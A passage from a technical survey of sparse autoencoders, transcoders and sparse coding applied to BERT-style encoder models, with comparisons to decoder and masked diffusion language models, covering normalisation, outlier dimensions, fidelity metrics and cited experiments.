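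For example, suppose x is (1, −1, 1, −1) and a layer part adds (0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75). The sum is (1.75, −0.25, 0.25, −1.75), which a pre-norm model passes on unchanged. A post-norm model divides the sum by its standard deviation, 1.25, and passes on (1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1.4). This shrinks the contributions of both x and the addition to 80% of their original size. BERT-base has 24 such steps, and if each had the same effect, less than 1% of the original vector would be left after the last one, though the learned gains can offset some of this. Normalisation can even cancel an addition entirely. If the layer part adds (2, −2, 2, −2) to x, the sum is (3, −3, 3, −3), which normalisation turns back into x.

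A researcher can still train an SAE on a single BERT layer, but comparing layers is harder because a latent's value may halve between layers 4 and 8 even if no layer has removed the feature. Ablating a latent by subtracting its contribution from a post-norm vector also changes the next s, which makes every other feature slightly larger or smaller. In a pre-norm model, the other contributions to the sum keep their size, although the inputs to later parts of the model still change.

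BERT has one extra site, the sum just before normalisation, where the latest contribution has not yet been rescaled. The vector after normalisation is the better default because it is the input to the next part of the network.

According to *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which analyses a decision system built on ModernBERT-large, the first of the model's 28 layers and every third one after it use global attention. The other 18 limit each position's attention to 64 tokens on either side. An SAE placed after a global layer may therefore capture more distant context than one placed after two local layers. The inputs in *Deneb-Vritra* average only 101 tokens, so the local layers cover most of each text, but the choice of layer could matter a great deal for a document of several thousand tokens.

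### Outlier dimensions

In BERT and RoBERTa, a few coordinates are far larger in magnitude than the rest at almost every token. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, examined more than 3.5 million vectors from each model. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of them. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88.2%.

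Such a coordinate can distort an SAE's training because the reconstruction error is a sum of squares. Suppose 767 coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, while one has an average of −12 and a standard deviation of 3. The outlier then accounts for 44% of the average squared length. Most of that comes from its constant average, which the SAE's offset b can absorb. But its variation counts as much in the loss as that of 36 ordinary coordinates, so training favors latents that track it. The constant part can also inflate the results. If a researcher divides the error by the vectors' squared length instead of their variation around the average, an SAE that always returns the average vector appears to explain 42% of the data.

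Ghanadian and colleagues scale their activations so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions. This makes it easier to reuse the same sparsity penalty on different models, but it multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so the outlier's share doesn't change. Standardising each coordinate separately solves this problem, but coordinates the model barely uses then count as much as important ones. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which trains one SAE per layer of the RNA language model RiNALMo, standardises this way and saves the statistics with the SAEs so that users can reverse the scaling.

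It is less clear why the outliers exist. Luo and colleagues found that BERT's outlier is also the lowest value in the embedding for the first position, which holds [CLS], and argue that layer normalisation spreads it to all tokens. When they trained RoBERTa without position embeddings, the outliers disappeared. However, that model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 354, against 4.3 for the normal version, so it had learned so little that the outliers could be missing for other reasons. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes them to large gains and biases in layer normalisation acting together, and *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) connects them to how common a token is. These explanations may all be partly right. An SAE trained on raw BERT activations could therefore learn latents for position or word frequency, which would be real features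 of the model but probably not the ones a researcher hopes to find.

Deleting the outliers can be safe in vectors taken from a model but harmful inside the model itself. Luo and colleagues set them to zero in extracted vectors, and accuracy on Word-in-Context rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. *BERT Busters* disabled the corresponding normalisation weights inside the model, less than 0.0001% of all parameters, and performance dropped sharply. This is probably because later layers rely on the outliers, even though a comparison of word meanings doesn't need them. A researcher can therefore scale the outliers down to train an SAE, but must restore them before splicing the SAE's output into the model.

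Decoder models tend to have a different version of the problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes "massive activations", which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a small number of tokens, often the same tokens that attract excess attention. Leaving out those tokens may be enough in decoders, but it would not help in BERT, where the outlier appears at nearly every token. Sun and colleagues identify pre-norm design as the main reason that massive activations and excess attention occur together. ModernBERT is also pre-norm and may resemble decoder models in this respect, so its activations are worth checking before choosing a remedy.

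### Checking fidelity at masked positions

To measure loss recovered in an encoder model, a researcher can mask 15% of the tokens, run the model three times with the same masks, and average the loss over the masked tokens in each run. The three runs give the normal loss H, the loss H* when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and the loss H₀ when zeros replace them.

Suppose the losses are H = 2.0, H* = 2.4 and H₀ = 10. The score is (2.4 − 10) / (2.0 − 10) = 0.95. The rise of 0.4 in the loss increases perplexity by 49% even though the score is close to 1, so it is better to report the raw losses as well.

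Including visible positions would make the score misleading. At those positions the model can copy the input token, which is far easier than predicting a masked token from context. Suppose a 100-token text has 15 masked tokens, and the SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 at masked positions, as before, and from 0.05 to 0.06 at visible ones. If zeroing gives a loss of 10 everywhere, averaging over all positions produces a score of 0.993. The SAE is no better than before, but most of the score now measures whether it preserves the identity of visible tokens.

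A researcher also has to decide where to insert the reconstruction. Inserting it at every position tests the whole dictionary. If it is inserted only at visible positions, the test measures whether the SAE keeps the information those tokens supply as context, and the SAE never receives mask vectors, which it was not trained on. This second test gets weaker in later layers. After the last layer, the prediction for a masked token depends only on the vector at its own position, so replacing the others cannot change the loss.

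Probing does not use the model's output. The researcher picks the few latents most closely related to a labelled concept and trains a simple classifier on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses probing to compare a standard SAE with a "bypass" version on four text classification datasets, with 1, 20 or 100 latents. The classifiers receive either the average latent values over up to 64 non-padding tokens or the values at the final token. Averaging suits an encoder model without any changes. Using the final token makes sense for a decoder model because only that token can draw on the whole text, but in BERT the final token is usually [SEP].

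### What a latent does to the output

In a decoder model, you can quickly estimate which next tokens a latent promotes by multiplying its direction by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores. The promoted tokens are those with the highest scores. BERT's masked-prediction head applies an extra layer, with a nonlinear function and a normalisation step, before that matrix, so this shortcut is only a rough guide. A better method is to add some of the latent's direction to the vector at a masked position, run the rest of the model, and compare the token scores with and without this addition. These scores are for the masked token, not the next one. They also depend on the sentence, so finding a latent's typical effect requires many sentences.

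A classifier outputs a probability for each class instead of token scores. For each latent, Kerrigan and colleagues collect the articles that activate it, tabulate the predicted and true topics, and plot the average class probabilities against the latent's value. One latent is active on sports statistics, and the model gives a high probability to Sports whatever the latent's value. That could simply be because sports articles contain sports statistics. The researchers acknowledge that their rankings show correlations, not causes. They could test for causation by subtracting the latent's contribution and checking whether the probability of Sports falls.

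Even that test can fail in the last layer simply because of a latent's position. A standard BERT or ALBERT classifier bases its decision on the last-layer [CLS] vector. No attention step remains to carry information from other positions to [CLS], so editing latents at those positions cannot change the result. Ghanadian and colleagues chose the last layer because they expected its features to be the most relevant to the decision, and then took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a post. If their classifier works in the standard way, many of those values come from positions that could no longer influence the decision. An SAE in an earlier layer would avoid this problem.

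Their main finding comes from a second ALBERT model, which they fine-tuned partly on posts written by ChatGPT to cover neglected topics. For 11 of 13 topics, posts on the topic were then further from unrelated posts in the space of SAE latents. For relationship problems, the distance rose from 0.178 to 0.513. But the topic posts in the test were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real. A more likely explanation than the one they give is that the model learned to tell synthetic posts from real ones by their style, which would increase the distance without making the topics any clearer.

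Researchers usually evaluate steering in a decoder model by judging the text it generates. An encoder model allows more limited but more precise measurements. In "The film was [MASK]", a researcher can strengthen a latent for praise and measure the change in the probability of "great". The text stays fixed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the edit, whereas during generation each altered word also changes the context for the next one. The system in *Deneb-Vritra* places a mask token before each possible choice and calculates the choices' probabilities from the vectors at those tokens, so a researcher could also measure how steering shifts the decision. These tests cannot show whether the steered model would still produce sensible text.

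### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

SAEs describe the vectors at one point in a network but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A transcoder goes further by imitating a layer's feed-forward part. It takes the same input and predicts the output through a small number of active latents. Transcoders work on encoder models unchanged, because the feed-forward part processes each position separately in both kinds of model.

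Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, applied the idea to the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 6 layers and vectors of 320 numbers. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents of one layer also help to predict the feed-forward outputs of all later layers:

ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ + b_ℓ

Here a₁ holds the latents of layer 1, and W_{1→ℓ} contains their directions for layer ℓ. The researchers replaced all the feed-forward parts with this sum and tested whether a simple classifier could still recognise protein families from the final output. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the original model and 0.50 when each layer had its own independent transcoder. With about 150 selected latents, less than 1% of the total, the classifier still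 scored 0.73.

The result is limited because Tsui and colleagues kept the attention outputs of the original ESM-2. When they also computed attention from the reconstructed vectors, performance fell substantially as errors accumulated. Work on decoder models commonly fixes attention in a similar way, but this is a serious gap when comparing encoders with decoders, because attention is where they differ. The test also measures how well a classifier recognises protein families, not how well the replacement model predicts hidden amino acids, so the scores are not comparable with loss recovered.

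They also used the transcoder to steer the model by setting chosen latents to a multiple of their highest normal value. They then converted the final output into amino-acid probabilities and selected the most likely mutations, up to five per protein. The cross-layer version beat the independent transcoders in 71% of comparisons. A neural network estimated the quality of the new proteins, so laboratory tests would be needed to confirm it. For proteins, the encoder work came first. A few months later, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) extended cross-layer transcoders to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins, in *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*.

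Crosscoders are dictionaries that cover several layers. One set of latents receives a token's vectors from all of these layers and reconstructs them all, so a feature that persists through the network needs only one latent. The method doesn't depend on attention direction either, but BERT's outliers would need scaling in every layer, or the worst would dominate the total error.

The size of a crosscoder latent's directions can also overstate how many layers the latent depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight sites in each of four decoder models. Judged by the size of their directions, the latents were spread over more than seven sites, but zeroing the input from one site at a time showed that they depended on only about two. The zeroing test is the better measure for studying whether token identity fades and returns in BERT, because a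 latent could have large directions in the middle layers without depending on input from those layers.

Attribution graphs combine transcoder latents into a map of how the model reaches an output on one particular text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the nodes as the token embeddings, the active latents at each layer and position, and the output scores. It fixes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the on-off state of the latents at their values for that text. The remaining computation is linear, so each edge has a definite weight, which is essentially a product of three terms:

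source latent's direction × J × target latent's input weights

J describes how a change at the source's layer and position carries through to the target's. In a decoder model, J is zero whenever the target's position comes before the source's. In an encoder model, a source can affect targets at earlier or later positions, but J is still zero unless the target is in a later layer, so the graph has no loops. In "The bank was steep", a latent at "steep" in layer 2 can affect one at "bank" in layer 4, which can in turn affect another at "steep" in layer 6.

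Fixing the normalisation factors also solves BERT's post-norm problem for a single text. Once each s is a known number, the contributions from different layers add up, each with a known multiplier. The multipliers vary between texts, so edge weights from different BERT graphs are harder to compare.

An encoder graph is also larger. With 100 tokens, a decoder model has 5,050 pairs of source and target positions between two layers, while an encoder model has 10,000. Researchers already have to prune decoder graphs heavily. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the latents that account for 80% of the effect on the final score and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effects. In an encoder model, each masked position has its own prediction and needs its own graph, so the natural endpoint for a graph is the score of one token at one masked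 position.

Such a graph could show that information from "steep" changed the representation of "bank", but not why "bank" attended to "steep", because the attention pattern is fixed. Explaining the attention would require a method that also breaks down how the model computes its attention weights.

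## Early sparse coding of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained a sparse dictionary to decompose activations from all 12 layers of BERT-base, two years before Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, then tried to measure how sparse such activations are. Both groups used sparse coding, an older method that also learns a dictionary but searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation instead of computing them with an encoder, as an SAE does.

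### Sparse coding of word vectors

Sparse coding was applied to static word vectors before it was applied to BERT. Models such as GloVe give each word one fixed vector, typically of 300 numbers, based on the words that occur near it. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned these into vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of them zero. To test whether the new coordinates were easier to interpret, they showed people four words that scored highly on one coordinate and an "intruder" that didn't. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". People found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

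*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) used sparse coding to separate word senses, for example by linking the clothing sense of "tie" to words like "shoe" and "jacket". In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues broke the vector for "apple" into factors for technology, fruit, desserts and living things. When they added four times the "female" factor to the vector for "king", the nearest word to the result was "queen". Just under 10% of the factors had no meaning that they could identify.

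A static vector for "apple" is the same in a recipe and a phone review, so its factors represent the word's senses without showing which one applies. BERT gives the word a different vector in each sentence, so a dictionary trained on those vectors might identify the right sense.

### One dictionary for twelve layers

For an activation x and a dictionary Φ, Yun and colleagues look for the coefficients α that minimise

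½‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σ αᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0

This is essentially the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but an algorithm called FISTA computes the coefficients α instead of a network. FISTA starts with every coefficient at zero. It then moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, subtracts a small amount for the penalty and sets negative values to zero. It repeats these steps until the values settle, extrapolating from its last two estimates to get there faster.

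Yun and colleagues ran up to 1,000 such steps on each batch of 200 vectors, then updated the dictionary once. They gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. They tried penalties between 0.03 and 3 and chose λ = 0.27. Training took 200,000 dictionary updates and about two days on one consumer graphics card.

They trained a single dictionary on the outputs of all the layers, reasoning that each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a direction written early should still be there later. BERT's post-norm design makes this only approximately true. A shared dictionary also lets a researcher follow one factor through the network without matching up separately trained dictionaries. Each layer's vector still gets its own coefficients, unlike in a crosscoder.

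To find where a factor matters most, Yun and colleagues average its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer and plot this "importance score" across layers. Some curves peak in the early layers and then slowly decline, while others build up and peak late. The same plot for BERT's individual coordinates shows no clear pattern.

An early peak does not necessarily mark the layer where a meaning emerges. The score uses the 1,000 words that activate the factor most, which can change from layer to layer. A factor can score highly in the lowest layers because it responds to a word regardless of its sense. The curves are fairly smooth, which Yun and colleagues take as a sign that BERT carries features forward and develops them gradually. Some smoothness is expected anyway, because each layer's output includes its input.

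### Words, sentences and longer passages

Yun and colleagues sort the factors into three levels. Factors that peak early usually respond to one word in one sense, such as "mind" as the seat of thought. Those that peak after layer 6 mostly respond to patterns in a phrase or sentence. For several of these later factors, they measured the share of the 200 strongest examples that fit the pattern at different layers.

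| Pattern | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 6 (%) | Layer 8 (%) | Layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happens | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Measurement converted in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |

A researcher would probably not have thought to look for the conversion factor, which responds to text like "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". At layers 4 and 6 it responds to brackets and numbers, and only in later layers to the whole pattern. These percentages cover only the strongest examples, so they don't measure how many conversions the factor misses. Top examples from one corpus can also suggest a pattern that another corpus does not support, a problem known as the interpretability illusion.

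Yun and colleagues also wrote their own sentences to test one factor, which they had labelled "consecutive adjectives" because it responded to phrases in reviews such as "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". The table gives the factor's activation at layer 8.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original review | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
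| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Unrelated sentence containing a quotation mark | 0.0 |

These numbers fit the label poorly, although Yun and colleagues take them as confirmation. The version with neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") has a longer run of adjectives than the one with three removed, yet it activates the factor less. The factor seems to respond to the language of praise and criticism at least as much as to consecutive adjectives. The test is still much more informative than a list of top examples because it reveals this mismatch.

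The third level covers patterns that span longer passages. One factor responds to repeated text, regardless of its content, and another to the opening of a biography. Their importance curves look like those of sentence-level factors, so the researchers had to read examples to tell the two groups apart. They used LIME to estimate how much each token contributes to a factor's activation. LIME replaces random tokens with an "unknown" token, records how the activation changes, and fits a linear model to the results. For the biography factor, the birth date, names, family relations and career all contributed.

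LIME is particularly useful for an encoder model because the tokens that matter can come before or after the active one. In a decoder model, a latent for repetition could activate only once the text starts to repeat. In BERT, it could also activate during the first occurrence, but Yun and colleagues did not test this.

### The verb "left"

The most detailed example is factor 30, which Yun and colleagues interpret as the verb "left" in the sense of leaving or exiting. At layer 0, its strongest examples include "left his family", "left wing" and "left hand". By layer 2, most of the strongest examples have the verb sense, and by layer 4 all of them do.

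Factor 30's response to "left" was checked on the Brown corpus, in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. At layer 0, the factor was on average no more active when "left" was a verb than when it wasn't. At layer 2 it was more active on the verb, and at layer 4 the activations for the two groups barely overlapped. A logistic regression on this one activation, which amounts to choosing a threshold, then predicted whether "left" was a verb.

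| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

The result is striking because the dictionary learned this direction without any labels. It is good evidence that BERT has computed the distinction by layer 4 and that a sparse dictionary can isolate it. But a difference of 0.2 points, with no error bars, is not enough to conclude that factor 30 is better than a fine-tuned BERT. The two taggers also have to label every word in the language, while the threshold was fitted to "left" alone.

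The labels also test less than the word "disambiguation" suggests, because they mark parts of speech rather than senses. The strongest examples of factor 30 include a will that "left everything to his son", where "left" is a verb but doesn't mean exiting. The labels also couldn't distinguish a riverbank from a financial institution, since "bank" is a noun in both senses.

Yun and colleagues chose "left" after seeing what the factor responded to, so the result gives little indication of how many ambiguous words have such a clean factor. Some of their other examples are clearly worse. They describe factor 33 as "light" in the sense of what makes things visible, and say that all its top words have a single sense. But the examples they list include a light-brown Volkswagen, a light-industrial building and pirates shown in a sympathetic light. This factor probably responds to the word "light"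 largely regardless of its meaning.

Factor 30 also does not show that attention in both directions helps, because the words before "left" can be enough to identify it as a verb, as in "he has left". Yun and colleagues did not remove the factor to see whether BERT's predictions changed, so it is unclear whether BERT uses it.

### Measuring sparsity

A readable factor does not prove that activations are sums of a few directions. Deng and colleagues wanted to test that assumption separately. Counting the nonzero coefficients is an obvious measure, but it gives a tiny coefficient the same weight as a large one, and on artificial data it overestimated the number of features. They proposed a "normalized loss" instead:

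(average squared error + λ × average sum of coefficients) / (λ × average largest coefficient)

A lower score means a sparser activation. If the reconstruction is perfect, the score is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest. An activation with coefficients 4, 2 and 2 scores 8/4 = 2, because the two weaker features each count as half. Reconstruction error raises the score, so with λ = 0.1 and a squared error of 0.2, the same activation scores (0.2 + 0.8)/0.4 = 2.5.

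To check the measure, they generated activations from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions, varied how many were active, and added noise. The normalized loss closely followed the true level of sparsity, with features again counted by strength, up to a value of about 20, and then levelled off. The loss also separated sparse data from three kinds of data with no such structure: Gaussian noise, noise with occasional extreme values, and vectors whose coordinates were all plus or minus the same number.

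If there are far more features than dimensions, sparse data start to look like Gaussian noise, and the measure may fail to tell them apart. Superposition is thought to let real models represent many features, so a poor score would not rule out a sparse structure.

Deng and colleagues first applied the measure to the token embeddings of four small BERT models, three TinyStories models (small decoder models trained on simple children's stories), and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. All the embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian noise. The number of active features grew more slowly than the embedding size. In GPT-2, the embedding of "season" split into factors for television series, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

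BERT's embeddings were slightly sparser than those of the TinyStories models. The models differ in training text and tokenizer, and either could explain a small difference, so it shouldn't be attributed to BERT's bidirectional attention. Both kinds of model look up token embeddings in a table before the first attention layer, so "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence. Attention and the training objective can influence the embeddings only indirectly, because training adjusts the table's entries.

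Deng and colleagues then measured activation sparsity in every layer of the four BERT models, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Activations became less sparse in the middle layers and then sparser again towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers detect many higher-level features and that the last layers keep only those needed for "next token prediction". BERT doesn't predict next tokens, so their explanation for the last layers can't be right as stated.

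Predicting masked tokens is a better candidate explanation. In Voita and colleagues' masked model, information about the current token also fell and then recovered near the top, and a vector that mostly represents one token could well need fewer features. But Deng and colleagues did not measure the later layers of any decoder model, so the same curve might appear there too. They also used one fixed λ for all layers of a model, because adjusting it to the size of the coefficients took too much computing power. If vector size varies between layers, that could explain part of the curve.

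### From iterative coding to SAE encoders

Cunningham and colleagues cite the BERT dictionary as similar earlier work, and the differences between the two show how the field changed in 2023.

| | Yun and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
| Dictionary | One for all layers | One per layer |
| Finding the coefficients | FISTA, up to 1,000 steps | SAE encoder, one step |
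| Judging the features | Reading examples, test sentences, one labelled word | Automated scores, edits to activations, splicing |

The new tests revealed problems that the BERT studies could not have detected. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their dictionary's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Deng and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 98% of the variance in every BERT layer, but without the same test, we cannot know how much the unexplained variance matters to BERT's predictions.

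Researchers came to prefer the one-step SAE encoder mainly because it is fast. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained SAE encoder processes about 1.8 million tokens per second on one graphics card, compared with 13,000 for an iterative method that picks one direction at a time. At those speeds, encoding 8 billion tokens would take about 74 minutes with the SAE encoder and about a week with the iterative method.

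A one-step encoder is faster, but its coefficients are less accurate. Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a two-dimensional space: (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first three activations below contain the first direction at strength 1, so its latent should be 1 in each. The last column shows the latent computed by a one-step encoder that takes the dot product of the activation and the first direction, then sets negative results to zero.

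| Activation | Directions present | Correct value | One-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | First and second | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, −0.8) | First and third | 1 | 0.4 |
| (−1.2, 0) | Second and third | 0 | 0 |

Other weights don't help. The encoder can treat the second and third activations alike only by ignoring the second coordinate, and then it can't give 1 and 0.4 the same result without ignoring the first coordinate too.

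An iterative method can correct its first estimate. For (0.4, 0.8), the first step also gives 0.4 for each of the two directions present. These values reconstruct only (0.16, 0.32), so the second step uses the remainder, (0.24, 0.48), to raise both to 0.64. The third step raises them to 0.78, and further steps bring them closer to 1. With an L1 penalty, they would stop slightly short of 1, so iterative coding doesn't avoid shrinkage.

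In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that this limitation is general. A linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover all sparse codes, even when the directions are known and exact recovery is possible. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, iterative coding matched the true coefficients more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder did.

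The advantage was less clear on a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained both methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, and the features had similar automated interpretability scores, with a median F1 of around 0.6. They suspect that their iterative method was poorly tuned. A third method, which computes the coefficients in one pass through an encoder with an extra hidden layer, scored 0.83. A somewhat more powerful encoder may therefore provide much of the benefit without the slow iterative search.

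Better coefficients are also of limited use if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with FISTA. On artificial data this barely improved recovery of the true features, whereas FISTA with the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, switching to an iterative method did recover much of the performance lost when the paper's compressed dictionaries were spliced into Qwen and Llama models. The two results are compatible because the papers measure different things, and a better search can rebuild an activation more accurately even from the wrong directions.

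Using FISTA during training as well, as Yun and colleagues did, can produce a better dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B and tested the coefficients on eight text classification datasets. The gain was consistent but small, with an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier trained directly on the activations. But on their artificial data, FISTA learned poor dictionaries once there were thousands of features.

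*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for iterative coding. Bruno Olshausen co-authored both this paper and the 2021 BERT study. Its method, BeFOND, lets overlapping directions suppress each other during the search and speeds up the learning of rare features. With 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others, compared with 0.748 for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. Another iterative method scored 0.685, so iteration alone doesn't explain the improvement. BeFOND's repeated steps still require more computation than an SAE.

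All four recent works test iterative coding only on decoder models. It is therefore unclear whether a better search or a better-trained dictionary would separate the senses mixed together in BERT factors like the one for "light", or whether BERT itself represents those senses close together.

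## Side-by-side experiments on text models

Two projects have each applied a single dictionary method to text models with and without a causal mask. *DLM-Scope* trains SAEs on two text generators that attend in both directions and on two ordinary decoder models. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, compare BERT and RoBERTa with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models in *DLM-Scope* are better matched, but none is an encoder model like BERT. The encoder models that Garg and colleagues studied differ from their decoder models in size, training and much else.

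### Diffusion models as stand-ins for encoder models

A masked diffusion language model generates text from a prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, repeating these steps until no masks remain. *DLM-Scope* covers two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA-8B.

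| | BERT | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Both directions | Both directions | Both directions | Earlier tokens only |
| Tokens predicted in training | A selected 15% | The masked ones, from 0 to 100% | The masked ones, from 0 to 100% | Every next token |
| Random replacement tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Position that predicts token i | i | i | i − 1 | i − 1 |
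| Purpose | Representing text | Generating text | Generating text | Generating text |

Like encoder models, diffusion models attend in both directions and learn by predicting masked tokens, but developers train them to generate text. BERT's training masks about 12% of tokens, while LLaDA's masks half on average because each text gets its own masking rate between 0 and 1. Nie and colleagues stress this difference because the varying rate makes the training loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes LLaDA a proper generative model.

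The other differences between LLaDA and BERT should also affect the features a dictionary learns. LLaDA's training doesn't include random replacement tokens, so it is less likely than BERT to learn a feature for words that don't fit their context. LLaDA's loss also counts only masked tokens, whereas BERT's includes some visible ones, so in LLaDA the vector at a visible word is useful only as context for predictions elsewhere. A result from LLaDA is therefore good evidence about what two-way attention and masked prediction do in a large model, but weaker evidence about BERT.

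### How closely the pairs match

In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe how they built Dream from Qwen2.5-7B. They kept its configuration, started from its trained weights and continued training with masked prediction on 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. They also kept the offset of a decoder model, so the vector at position i still predicts token i + 1.

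LLaDA has no such link to Llama 3 8B. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3, with a different tokenizer and different data. The architectures are similar, but LLaDA's attention is simpler and has more parameters, and its feed-forward layers are smaller to compensate. Any of these differences could cause the dictionaries of LLaDA and Llama to differ.

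The Qwen–Dream pair is therefore much closer. Any differences between the two models arose during Dream's last 580 billion training tokens, when the data changed along with the attention mask and objective. But if SAEs find the same feature in both models, Dream may simply have inherited it from Qwen, so the match is little evidence of whether a model trained from scratch with two-way attention would learn it.

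Models with similar weights do not necessarily compute in similar ways either. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the answer on four tasks, and kept the 1,000 most important connections in each model. The table shows approximately how many of these connections the two models share, calculated from the paper's overlap scores. The depth columns give the average layer of the important components, weighted by their contribution.

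| Task | Shared connections | Depth in Qwen | Depth in Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name after a short story | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Giving a later year than the one mentioned | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

On the last two tasks, which depend on constraints across the whole sequence, the computation shifts from the middle layers in Qwen to the first few layers in Dream. The overlap in connections is less orderly, since the models share more of them on the missing-phrase task than on the name task. Kong and colleagues analysed only examples that both models solved, which left 20% of the arithmetic problems, but the shift in depth held when they resampled the prompts and also appeared in a second pair of models. SAEs at layer 5 of both models may therefore capture different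 stages of the same task, with Dream midway through and Qwen barely started.

### Masked and visible positions

*DLM-Scope* uses TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on all four models. For each model, the researchers trained SAEs at six layers and six sparsity levels, each on 150 million tokens from the same public corpus. For a decoder model, they ran the text through the model and collected the vectors. For a diffusion model, they first drew a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and masked each token with probability t, then trained one SAE on the vectors at masked positions and another on those at visible positions.

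The split makes sense because a single dictionary would have to divide its latents between masked and visible positions, in proportions that change with t. All masked positions start from the same token embedding, so in the lowest layers their vectors differ only by what attention has added. Vectors at visible positions start from the embeddings of thousands of different tokens.

In LLaDA, the split between masked and visible positions also separates predicting tokens from supplying context. In Dream it does so only partly, because each position predicts the token after it. When the token before a mask is visible, the vector that predicts the masked token is in the visible-position SAE's training data. If masking rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens for about a third of masked tokens. Some latents from Dream's visible positions may therefore promote next tokens, much like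 Qwen's.

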